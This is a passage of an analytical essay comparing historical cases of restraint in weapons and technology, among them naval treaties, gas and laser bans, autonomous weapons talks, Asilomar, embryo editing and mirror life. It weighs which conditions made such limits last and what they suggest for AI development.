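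Naval competition then moved to ships whose numbers the treaty didn't limit. The treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons, and the navies were soon building cruisers right up to the cap. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on numbers. In 1930 a second treaty, signed in London, limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan, but it exempted most ships under 600 tons. Japan responded by building small torpedo boats that carried the guns of much larger ships. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934, killing about 100 of its crew. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers also secretly exceeded the 10,000-ton cap.

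The Washington treaty even helped create the weapon that replaced the battleship. The treaty let the United States and Japan each finish two large hulls as aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them. Japan's two, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Many Japanese officers regarded the lower ratio as an insult and a danger. They gained influence after the army seized Manchuria in 1931, which made war with the United States more likely. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Within a year Japan had secretly begun building the battleship *Yamato*, nearly twice the old maximum size.

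Leaving the treaty was probably a mistake for Japan even in military terms. The treaty had restrained a rival with far more shipyards and steel, as some Japanese admirals pointed out at the time. In 1940 Congress authorised an expansion of the American navy by about 70 per cent, which Japan could not match. But a limit that benefits the weaker side lasts only as long as that side's leaders believe it benefits them, and by 1934 the admirals who believed this had lost the argument.

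### Submarines and the bombing of cities

Other limits allowed a weapon but restricted how armed forces could use it. Under the old law of the sea, a warship that stopped a merchant ship had to give warning and see the crew to safety before sinking it. Governments applied the same rule to submarines, which depend on hiding. A submarine on the surface is slow and fragile, and Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that even a lightly armed merchant ship could threaten it.

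Germany tried to follow the rule early in the First World War, wavered for two years, and in February 1917 began sinking ships without warning throughout the waters around Britain. Governments nevertheless restated the rule in the London treaty of 1930 and again in a 1936 protocol that Germany joined. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia*, apparently because the captain took it for an armed ship. Britain armed its merchant ships, and Germany gradually dropped the remaining restrictions. The United States had gone to war in 1917 largely over this kind of attack, but within hours of Pearl Harbor it ordered its submarines to sink Japanese merchant ships without warning.

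The rules on bombing cities relied on a similar misjudgement about technology. A 1907 Hague convention prohibited the bombardment of "undefended" towns. The negotiators didn't foresee that bombers would reach defended ones so easily, or that almost every city would have some defences.

Britain and Germany both began the Second World War by avoiding each other's cities. Lamberth and Scharre trace the collapse of this restraint to an accident in August 1940, when German crews who had lost their way bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler then ordered nightly raids on London. The accident mattered, but this account makes the earlier restraint look broader than it was. Germany had already bombed Warsaw in 1939 and Rotterdam in May 1940. It spared London for longer because Britain could bomb Berlin in return, which Poland and the Netherlands could not do.

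Reciprocity seems to explain most wartime restraint. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too, and that unilateral restraint "is rare." Reciprocity works badly if the parties can break a rule by accident, because the victim can't tell a navigator's mistake from a change of policy.

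This is one reason Lamberth and Scharre think complete bans survive wars better than rules that permit some uses. It is easy to see whether an army has used gas, but hard to tell whether a bomb that hit a house was meant for the railway yard behind it. But gas was also much less useful than bombers or submarines, so the simplicity of the gas ban may have mattered less than it seems. Lamberth and Scharre also listed the mine ban among the successful complete bans, but they wrote before the withdrawals, which suggest that a simple rule isn't enough to keep a threatened country from leaving.

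### Blinding lasers

In 1995 governments banned blinding laser weapons, which hardly any army had yet adopted. Several countries had been developing them, and a Chinese company was already advertising one. The ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons one at a time. It prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye.

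This wording bans only one purpose for lasers, so armies can still use them to measure distances, guide bombs, damage sensors and dazzle people temporarily. Armies didn't have to change their plans or retrain their troops, and a soldier close enough to blind an enemy can usually shoot him. Lamberth and Scharre add that weapons are easier to ban before armies come to depend on them.

In 2023, about a year into the full-scale war between Russia and Ukraine, Lamberth and Scharre judged that the ban on blinding lasers had been successful. The ban has no inspectors, and compliance would be hard to check anyway, because it prohibits lasers based on their purpose and a strong enough dazzling laser can also blind. The most likely reason for its success is that armies don't much want the weapon, which limits how far anyone can generalise from it. The ban also came before anyone had stockpiles or factories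 to protect.

### Autonomous weapons

Campaigners hoped to repeat this early success with autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a person's approval. Governments began discussing them under the same convention about 13 years ago. Activists say drones have already struck targets independently in a few conflicts, although armies have not yet deployed them widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

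The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted formal negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin by the end of 2026. Before a conference in Geneva that November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting them. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 states supported a legally binding agreement by the middle of the week. However, the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

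*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account of the last night of the conference, though not a neutral one, since Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty. At about two in the morning on Saturday, 21 November, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all of those words. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

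States therefore agreed to develop some kind of rules by 2028 but left open whether they would be binding. ABC News reports that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it less favorably.

Autonomous weapons are much harder to ban than blinding lasers. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their operators, and a drone that can finish its attack alone is still useful when the link fails. An army that gave up such drones would lose a weapon it needs now. A ban would also be hard to verify, because the same drone could be legal or illegal depending on its software.

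Løvold concludes that governments serious about limits will have to pursue them outside the convention. The mine ban began this way, and Canada's group went from an invitation to a signed treaty in fourteen months. It did so by proceeding without the United States, Russia and China. An autonomous weapons treaty without those three countries would not cover the armies most likely to build such weapons in large numbers.

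## Have scientists and industries held back from tempting technologies in peacetime?

Scientists and companies that fall behind usually risk losing profit, prestige or credit for being first, much as AI laboratories do, rather than risking invasion. Their peacetime record is therefore a closer guide to AI laboratories than the record of armies. AI researchers are especially familiar with the pause that biologists agreed to among themselves in 1974.

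### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University was working with genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that these genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg held off because he couldn't be sure his staff were safe. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked.

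On 26 July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The following February about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and most of them agreed to resume under strict rules, so the moratorium amounted to a delay of seven months.

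The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, issued the rules in July 1976. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, with airlocks and showers at the highest level. They also required weaker bacteria, including one grade so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law on the subject, but the NIH could cut off funding to a laboratory that broke the rules.

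The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium "universally observed". Researchers gave up fairly little, since the moratorium covered only some experiments and everyone expected it to end soon. Most biologists also had not yet seen how much money the technique could make.

Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's gene-cloning method in November 1974, four months after both men had signed Berg's letter calling for a moratorium. The application didn't break the moratorium, which applied only to experiments. But Berg feared that publicity about the patent would derail the talks on safety, and when another scientist asked Cohen about it at Asilomar, Cohen refused to discuss it.

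Compliance got worse once scientists were competing for a valuable result. In early 1977 UCSF scientists were racing a Harvard group to clone the insulin gene, and a postdoctoral researcher, Axel Ullrich, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the clones for a time before destroying them. The breach became public only because a rumour reached a reporter. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

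The rules restricted the cloning of natural animal genes. Boyer's new company, Genentech, legally avoided this restriction by having chemists build artificial genes, and by September 1978 it had bacteria making human insulin. The NIH began relaxing its rules later that year, as experience suggested that the dangers were small. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, James Watson came to regret signing Berg's letter and campaigned against any law on DNA research.

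### Editing human embryos

At the opening of the Asilomar meeting, the biologist David Baltimore ruled out any discussion of engineering human beings. Scientists returned to the subject about forty years later, when a cheap and fairly precise tool called CRISPR made it practical to edit an embryo's DNA. Any child born from the embryo would pass the change to later generations. *Trust in Science* points out that the debate took the same course as in the 1970s, from informal talks to a published call for a ban on some uses, and then to a large conference.

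The conference Baltimore chaired in December 2015 concluded that making an edited baby would be irresponsible until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed to it. Many countries already prohibited making one. In the United States, Congress stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to do so.

In November 2018 MIT Technology Review found documents in a Chinese trial registry describing plans for gene-edited babies. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, then announced that twin girls had already been born. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors had safer ways to protect them from infection. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had urged him to stop, but none alerted the public. Baltimore called it a failure of self-regulation.

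Scientists almost unanimously condemned He Jiankui for creating gene-edited babies, work he had expected to make him famous. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China later made it a crime to implant a gene-edited embryo. As far as anyone knows, no one else has repeated the experiment. His third gene-edited baby was born in 2019, from a pregnancy already under way when he was condemned.

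The norm against edited babies has therefore survived its first serious breach, but keeping it has required little sacrifice. Most couples who carry a severe genetic disease can have their embryos tested and use a healthy one, so few would need editing to avoid passing the disease on. This could change if companies learned to edit for traits that many parents want. In 2025 a San Francisco company called Preventive announced about $30 million for research into embryo editing. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reports on Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Laboratory research of this kind doesn't break the norm, but it gives investors a reason to want the norm to end, which hardly anyone had in 2018.

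### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life uses almost entirely one form of each, with left-handed proteins and right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody can make one yet, but Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that it might become possible in ten to thirty years.

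In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed them to be safe. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants almost unnoticed. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might also be unable to attack it. The group asked funders not to pay for such work. One of its members, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been trying to build a mirror cell and gave it up.

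Many other scientists have since taken up the warning. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on mirror cells, though its advice is not binding. Also in 2025, the synthetic biologist John Glass said pretty much everyone agreed that making mirror life was a terrible idea. But according to Ireland (2026) in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, preventing it is proving harder than that agreement suggests.

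Researchers disagree about where to stop. Mirror molecules on their own can't reproduce, and they could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, would let drug companies make mirror proteins in large quantities. But it would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to build, so making one even for a good purpose would bring a mirror cell much closer. Some researchers want to stop before building a mirror ribosome, while others think this would sacrifice useful drugs to prevent something still decades away.

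Mirror life is the clearest example here of stopping early. No company sells it, few laboratories could attempt to make it, and few careers depend on it. But scientists have kept to the limit for only two years, and none of them could have broken it in that time, so their restraint has hardly been tested.

### Three cases from AI Impacts

AI Impacts has studied three technologies in its search for what it calls "resisted temptations". It found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then investigated the promising ones. This is a sensible way to find out whether such cases exist, but it can't show how common they are, because nobody counted the temptations people gave in to.

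Geoengineering is the largest of these temptations by estimated value. A fleet of aircraft could spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect a little sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) estimates the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. For one large country acting alone, the net gain might be about $10 billion a year. The larger figures assume that spraying would work well and cause little damage, which nobody has tested.

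For years, scientists' disapproval discouraged even theoretical research on solar geoengineering. Only one or two papers a year appeared before 2006, when the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Paul Crutzen published one. By 2009 there were more than fifty a year. Outdoor experiments remained blocked. In 2021 a Harvard team wanted to fly a balloon over northern Sweden just to test its equipment, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and environmental groups objected, and the flight never took place.

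This restraint is now weakening. In April 2022 the founder of the start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate, but Mexico responded by announcing a ban. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the planet, including small outdoor experiments.

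Nuclear power shows what benefits countries will forgo even after they have a working technology. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023) calculates that if reactors had replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, the country would have saved about $16 billion and avoided about 20,000 deaths from air pollution each year. Replacing natural gas instead would have saved almost no money and avoided about 2,000 deaths a year. Both estimates assume that better regulation would have made reactors much cheaper to build.

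The United States never banned reactors, but regulators kept adding safety requirements, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Regulation was probably not the only obstacle, because demand for electricity also grew more slowly after 1973 and high interest rates made large projects expensive. Italy more clearly chose to give up nuclear power. After the Chernobyl disaster, its voters turned against nuclear power in a referendum, and by 1990 the country had closed all four of its plants.

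The third case is the human challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine works. An ordinary trial has to wait for enough people to catch the disease by chance. Nobody ran challenge trials for Covid-19 vaccines, and AI Impacts estimates that they would have been worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023), AI Impacts' own summary of the project, gives a vaguer estimate of billions or trillions of dollars and many thousands of lives.

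Ethics boards hindered challenge trials. The United States began requiring these boards in the 1970s, after the public learned that government doctors in the Tuskegee study had left Black men with untreated syphilis for decades. During the pandemic, 38,659 people from 166 countries had volunteered for challenge trials by the time Britain approved one in February 2021, according to the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials*. By then, several vaccines were in use.

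### How a few people can stop a technology

AI Impacts concludes from these cases that a small group can block a single project and then build on that success. In the early 1960s local protesters stopped a reactor at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco. In West Germany, opposition to a plant at Wyhl grew into a national movement and helped create the Green Party. Blocking a project is easier than carrying one out, because protesters need to stop only one of the permits the builder requires.

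Delaying a technology can also make further delay more likely. Korzekwa points out that industries normally cut their costs by building more, so a country that builds few reactors never learns to build them cheaply, and the high price becomes another argument against them. Opponents of geoengineering object that nobody has shown it to be safe, and their opposition prevents the experiments that might do so.

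Public opinion is more powerful than a local protest but harder to steer. After Chernobyl, many people wanted no reactors at all, although the accident was a good argument for designing them better. France, which got about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, also had large protests, but they achieved much less there. The government had adopted its main building programme in the 1970s without a public or parliamentary debate.

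Scientists have the most influence over a field while it is young and small. Asilomar, mirror life and Crutzen, who ended a taboo with one paper, all fit this pattern. Korzekwa doubts a taboo would work as well on AI, because so many people have already built careers in it.

The cases differ in how many people had to hold back, how much they could have gained in the short term, and whether anyone would have noticed a breach.

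| Case | Who had to agree | Near-term profit | Would others see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small field, which mostly relied on one funder in the United States | Large, but few people saw it in 1974 | Often not, unless somebody talked |
| Embryo editing | Every laboratory and clinic with the skills, probably hundreds worldwide | Small so far, though investors hope for more | Possibly not until after a birth, if then |
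| Mirror life | A handful of laboratories | Almost none from the organism, more from mirror molecules | Probably, while the work needs large teams |
| Geoengineering | Every country able to pay for it | Little for any company, perhaps $10 billion a year for a large country | Yes at full scale, no for a few balloons |
| Nuclear power | One government or electorate at a time | Billions of dollars a year, spread across a whole country | Yes, from the start of construction |
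| Challenge trials | Regulators and ethics boards, any of which could refuse | Unclear for vaccine makers | Yes, because companies need approval to sell a vaccine |

Recombinant DNA was the only one of the six that quickly made particular people rich, and its limits gave way fastest. In the other cases, the benefits were small, distant or thinly spread. Korzekwa regards this as the main reason to doubt that the AI Impacts cases show strong resistance to temptation. Cleaner air from nuclear power would have saved thousands of lives, but utilities could not have charged for it. Pfizer would have gained little by finishing its vaccine a month earlier, since it could already sell every dose it made.

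Nuclear power is a partial exception. It could have saved utilities and their customers substantial money, and Germany and Italy closed plants that were already running. But neither country lost out to a rival in a way that threatened it, and both could burn coal or gas or import electricity.

### Refusals that did harm

Several of these refusals probably did more harm than good. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, Germany decided to close all its reactors, and it shut the last of them in April 2023. AI Impacts cites a study by Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha of the effects of closing the first half. Coal and gas plants replaced much of the lost output, which raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year, did $1.8 billion a year of climate damage and caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. Germany avoided nuclear waste and accident risks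 valued at about $0.2 billion a year. The value of avoiding a rare disaster is debatable, but it would have to be far higher than this estimate to change the result.

The harm from refusing challenge trials is less certain. Supporters can point to a good safety record. A review cited by the think tank IFP covered trials from 1980 to 2023 with more than 15,000 participants. It found no deaths and 24 serious adverse events, none of which led to more than a brief hospital stay. But doctors had chosen most of those diseases because they could treat them, and in early 2020 they had no good treatment for Covid-19.

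It is also unclear how much time challenge trials would have saved. Korzekwa thinks they may have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month. *A bioethical case against using human challenge trials for COVID-19* (2021) argues that they might not have sped up vaccines at all, and that ordinary trials had already produced several in record time. Britain's experience partly supports this scepticism. The government announced funding for a challenge trial in October 2020, and the first volunteers received the virus the following March, in a study meant only to find the dose that would infect people. A team working at that pace from April 2020 would have started infecting volunteers in September, two months before Pfizer had its results. Scientists would have needed to prepare sooner or work faster to save much time.

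Korzekwa suggests why refusals like these persist even when they do harm. People will blame an ethics board if it approves a trial and a volunteer dies, but if it refuses and the vaccine arrives a month late, the people who die in that month will never know that its decision affected them. The board therefore has almost as good a reason to refuse a trial that would have saved many lives as it has to refuse a dangerous one.

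## Which conditions recur where restraint lasted?

Most research comparing cases of restraint is about weapons. Scharre and Lamberth reviewed attempts to limit them, from the ancient Hindu Laws of Manu, which forbade poisoned and barbed weapons, to the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. They conclude that a limit succeeds when states want it (desirability) and can make it work (feasibility).

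### Wanting a limit and being able to keep it

Whether governments want to limit a weapon depends on its military value and on how horrible people think it is. A weapon can seem horrible because it causes cruel injuries, harms civilians, threatens the political order or could turn a crisis into a war. A government has to weigh keeping the weapon against denying it to enemies. On this account, the nuclear powers have kept nuclear weapons because they are far more useful than gas, even though they are also more horrible.

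Feasibility has four parts. States need a clear line, such as "no gas". They have to be able to keep to it in practice, which submarine captains couldn't. They have to be able to tell whether others are complying. Finally, the fewer states that must agree, the better. Verification doesn't always require inspectors. The American and Soviet missile treaties of the 1970s relied on means such as satellites, and the Washington Naval Treaty had no provision for verification, perhaps because governments assumed they could see battleships being built in one another's shipyards.

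Whether a limit is legally binding seems to matter much less. Since 1985 the Australia Group, an informal arrangement, has restricted exports that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Scharre and Lamberth also credit the United States and the Soviet Union with tacitly giving up anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation. This example is weaker than it sounds, because both countries tested anti-satellite weapons and the United States built neutron warheads in the 1980s, though it never deployed them in Europe.

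### Two lists of factors

Scharre and Lamberth built their model on the work of two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons*, looks mainly at the weapon itself and picks out six traits:

- **Effectiveness.** States rarely give up a weapon that wins wars or reaches enemies whom nothing else can reach. Flamethrowers and other incendiaries remain legal against soldiers partly because they reach into bunkers.
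- **Novelty.** The record is mixed, and includes early limits on gas and early resistance to limits on submarines.
- **Deployment.** A weapon that armies already use is harder to ban than one they don't.
- **Medical compatibility.** States tend to accept limits on weapons whose wounds defeat ordinary treatment, such as fragments that X-rays can't detect.
- **Disruptiveness.** Powerful states often try to ban weapons that threaten their lead, and nearly always fail.
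- **Notoriety.** A patient public campaign can turn opinion even against a weapon in wide use, as it did with landmines.

Crootof (2015) studies only bans and gives more weight to the agreement and the politics around it. In her account, a weapons ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes needless suffering, harms soldiers and civilians indiscriminately, isn't very effective or has a substitute. It also helps if the ban is clear and narrow, if earlier rules covered something similar, if the public cares, and if enough of the right states are committed. Most failed bans covered weapons that were extremely effective and could do something no other weapon could do at the time.

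Crootof's point about narrowness explains some odd failures. In 1907 governments meeting at The Hague tried to renew a ban on dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". Crootof suggests that more of them might have ratified it without that phrase, which also covered aeroplanes. She calls state commitment the best indicator of a ban's success, but it is less helpful as an explanation, because a theory of restraint mostly has to explain why states commit themselves.

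Watts thinks gas never offered much military advantage, so the ban on it is an ordinary case of states giving up a poor weapon. Crootof thinks gas has often proved useful, which makes the ban an exception to her own rule. Scharre and Lamberth are closer to Crootof. They point out that even the threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and shoot straight. Iraq's use of gas against Iran and the tear gas in Ukrainian trenches also suggest that she is right.

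They disagree about novelty too. Watts cites the historian Robert O'Connell's view that armies readily accept weapons that resemble older ones and tend to suppress those unlike any earlier weapon. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, merges the two lists into twelve factors and argues that familiar weapons are easier to ban because governments know what they are giving up. Both effects are plausible, so a weapon's novelty alone doesn't predict how a ban will fare.

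### Maas's longlist

Maas's longlist of about 160 candidate cases extends well beyond weapons treaties. It covers technologies that people delayed, never built or abandoned, whether one party decided this alone, several agreed on it, or somebody else imposed it. He put the list online while still working on it, with ratings of how strong the restraint was in each case and how well the case transfers to advanced AI. He calls these ratings subjective and says many of the cases need much more analysis, so the 160 cases are leads to investigate rather than confirmed examples.

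His essay for Verfassungsblog shows the range of cases. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet.

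Many of these cases would fail a strict test of restraint. The sawmill case was a misunderstanding. Teller's bomb would have added little to an arsenal that could already destroy any city. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine, but short range and slow charging explain it at least as well.

Maas's list is more useful for showing where decisions to stop come from. Watts, Crootof, and Scharre and Lamberth mostly study agreements between states, whereas in many of Maas's cases the decision was made within one government because of cost, a quarrel between departments or a change of leadership. In a few, officials seem to have been genuinely worried about the risks or about their country's standing. Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than rational self-interest would predict. This is hard to test without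 a comparable list of technologies that governments could have dropped but didn't.

He also names three conditions that seem to have helped a party stop by itself: the technology was far from working and offered no profit in the meantime, a single institution controlled the work, or the public disliked it. He thinks these conditions are absent or weaker for AI, and recommends restraint only as a backup strategy.

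### The cases side by side

The table lists eight cases, including two from outside the study of weapons. The nuclear row covers states that could have built a bomb but didn't.

| Case | Loss from holding back alone | Substitutes | Clear line? | Would others see a breach? | Who had to agree | Enforcement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amish | Some income | Hired drivers, compressed air, batteries | Yes for cars, less so for phones | Yes for cars, no for smartphones | One church district at a time | Shunning | About a century for cars, eroding for phones |
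| Tokugawa guns | Little for the shogunate, more for a rebellious lord | Swords, bows and old matchlocks | Fairly, through licences | Often, though secret makers existed | One government, which ruled the lords | The shogunate's power over the lords | Over two centuries, then rapid rearmament |
| Gas | Moderate in battle | Explosives, for most purposes | Yes | Usually if used, not if hidden | A few great powers, later nearly all states | Fear of retaliation, later inspections | Mostly held, with serious breaches |
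| Biological weapons | Small for a nuclear power | Nuclear weapons | Fairly, but defensive research looks similar | Rarely | Two superpowers at first | Almost none | The United States stopped, the Soviet Union cheated |
| Nuclear weapons | Possibly survival, less with a strong ally | An ally's protection | Yes for bombs, less so for enrichment | Often, because the materials are hard to make | A few dozen capable states | Inspections, sanctions, pressure from allies | No new nuclear state since 2006 |
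| Landmines | Small in the 1990s, large beside Russia now | Anti-vehicle mines and artillery, in part | Yes | Usually if used, less so if stored | Any state that wished to join | Reports and criticism | Most members stayed, five left |
| Blinding lasers | Almost none | Dazzling lasers, rifles | Yes, but it depends on the weapon's purpose | Possibly not before use | The few armies developing them | None | No known use in war by 2015, and still judged a success in 2023 |
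| Asilomar | Some months of research and credit | Other experiments | Yes | Often not | A small field | Peer pressure, later control of funding | The pause held, the later rules soon loosened |

How much a group stood to lose by holding back when others did not comes closest to explaining the outcomes. Restraint was easiest where that loss was small, as with blinding lasers, or where someone else reduced it, as the United States did for allies that went without nuclear weapons.

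Following one limit over time gives better evidence than comparing different cases, because so much else stays the same. The mine ban's text was the same in 2025 as in 1999, and the mines had hardly changed, but the danger from Russia had grown for the five countries that left. Japan rearmed when foreign warships arrived, and biologists grew careless about the rules once they were racing to clone a valuable gene. In each case, the disadvantages of restraint had grown, and people soon abandoned or neglected the limit.

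Verification and enforcement are less closely tied to whether restraint lasted. The ban on blinding lasers has neither and has lasted. Inspectors found gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration within a year, and Bashar al-Assad went on using gas. This is roughly what we would expect from the example of two rivals. A state needs to know what its rival is doing if holding back alone could lose it a war, but not if it would lose little. Verification therefore matters most for the weapons that states are most reluctant to give up.

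A clear line may be necessary, but it isn't enough. The mine ban is about as clear as a ban can be, yet that did not stop members from leaving. The number of members is also a poor guide, because what matters is whether they include the states that could do the others most harm. Crootof remarks that a ban would be hard to call a success if nearly every country ratified it except those that make or use the weapon.

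### Cases that break the pattern

States have sometimes limited weapons that their armed forces valued. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet missile defences, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 abolished a whole class of land-based missiles. Complicated rules usually make a limit less likely to last, but only two countries had to agree on these, and they applied in peacetime. Each side also badly wanted the limits that the treaties placed on the other. Both treaties lasted about thirty years before the United States withdrew.

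Expanding bullets are a stranger exception. Police forces use them regularly, so they plainly work, yet many states have renounced their use in war since 1899. Scharre and Lamberth trace this to an 1868 declaration against exploding bullets and admit that such choices are "not always logical". Old rules against poison probably helped the bans on gas and germ weapons in the same way. But precedent has limits, since states that had accepted a ban on bombing from balloons in 1899 were much less willing to ban bombing once they had aeroplanes.

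The Soviet biological programme is an exception in the opposite direction. By most of Crootof's factors, germ weapons should have been among the easiest to ban. They kill indiscriminately, are hard to use in battle, disgust nearly everyone and had been subject to an earlier treaty. Yet the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale. One missing condition was a reliable way to identify violations, the last of the twelve factors on the merged list.

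Tokugawa Japan doesn't fit Watts's view of disruptive weapons, because its rulers restricted a weapon that could have ended their rule. Unlike the popes who banned the crossbow, the shoguns could enforce the limit.

### What communities add

The Amish and the biologists each had a shared purpose, one of the conditions that theories of arms control mostly leave out. An Amish church asks what a tool will do to the community, so its members can judge a device that no rule mentions. The Hague ban on gas in projectiles offered no such guide when Germany released gas from cylinders. Scharre and Lamberth make a similar point when they advise governments to base early bans on a weapon's purpose, because its technical details will change. However, outsiders can't inspect a purpose, which is a bigger problem between rival armies than in a church whose members want roughly the same thing.

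Regular review also helps a rule keep up with the technology, but much depends on whether the old rule stays in force when nobody agrees on a new one. An Amish church keeps the old rule, whereas the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons expired after five years. By the time governments renewed it in 1907, aeroplanes were flying, and France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the new version. If the ban had continued by default, each of them would have had to withdraw openly, which would have been more awkward than not ratifying, though the ban might still have failed.

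Communities can also punish people through relationships they depend on, as with Amish shunning or the biologists' grants. The nearest equivalent among states is the American threat in the 1970s to abandon South Korea. By contrast, Assad could do without Syria's vote at the OPCW. The difference was whether the offender could get the same thing elsewhere. Such dependence is rare between great powers, which mostly don't rely on each other for protection.

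The comparison between churches and states fails when members leave. An Amish church that loses members can keep its rule, but when a state leaves a weapons treaty, the remaining states may have a neighbor that is no longer bound by it. Defection does a church much less harm, which is one reason it can let people go.

### How far to trust the pattern

Eight cases can't show which condition made restraint last. If each of the six conditions in the table were either present or absent, they could combine in 64 ways, and eight cases would cover at most eight. Crootof's twelve factors could combine in 4,096 ways. The cases also aren't independent, since the rules on gas and germs share a treaty and the ban on cluster munitions was modeled on the ban on mines.

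These cases aren't a random sample either. Watts, Crootof, and Scharre and Lamberth began with weapons that somebody had tried to regulate, so they barely cover the many weapons that armies adopted without objection. AI Impacts and Maas looked specifically for cases of restraint. Some of these surveys also repeat errors about famous cases. Scharre and Lamberth call Japan's 250 years without firearms one of the most successful weapons restrictions ever, and Maas lists a 250-year ban. Both descriptions resemble Noel Perrin's account, which historians of Japan have largely refuted. Scharre and Lamberth do note that Japan never outlawed guns, but they don't mention that guns were common in its villages.

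Explaining an outcome after the fact is much easier than predicting it. Poison, for example, is politically disruptive because assassins use it, so Watts's theory implies that states should have resisted banning it. They didn't, and he replies that poison disrupts politics rather than battles. That may be true, but a theory is hard to prove wrong if it can be adjusted this way. Watts acknowledges this and says that politics, timing and even personalities may matter more than anything about the weapon. Crootof's evidence is also weaker than it was in 2015, when she cited an American promise to stop making or acquiring banned landmines as a sign that states will sometimes give up a useful weapon. American policy has since moved the other way.

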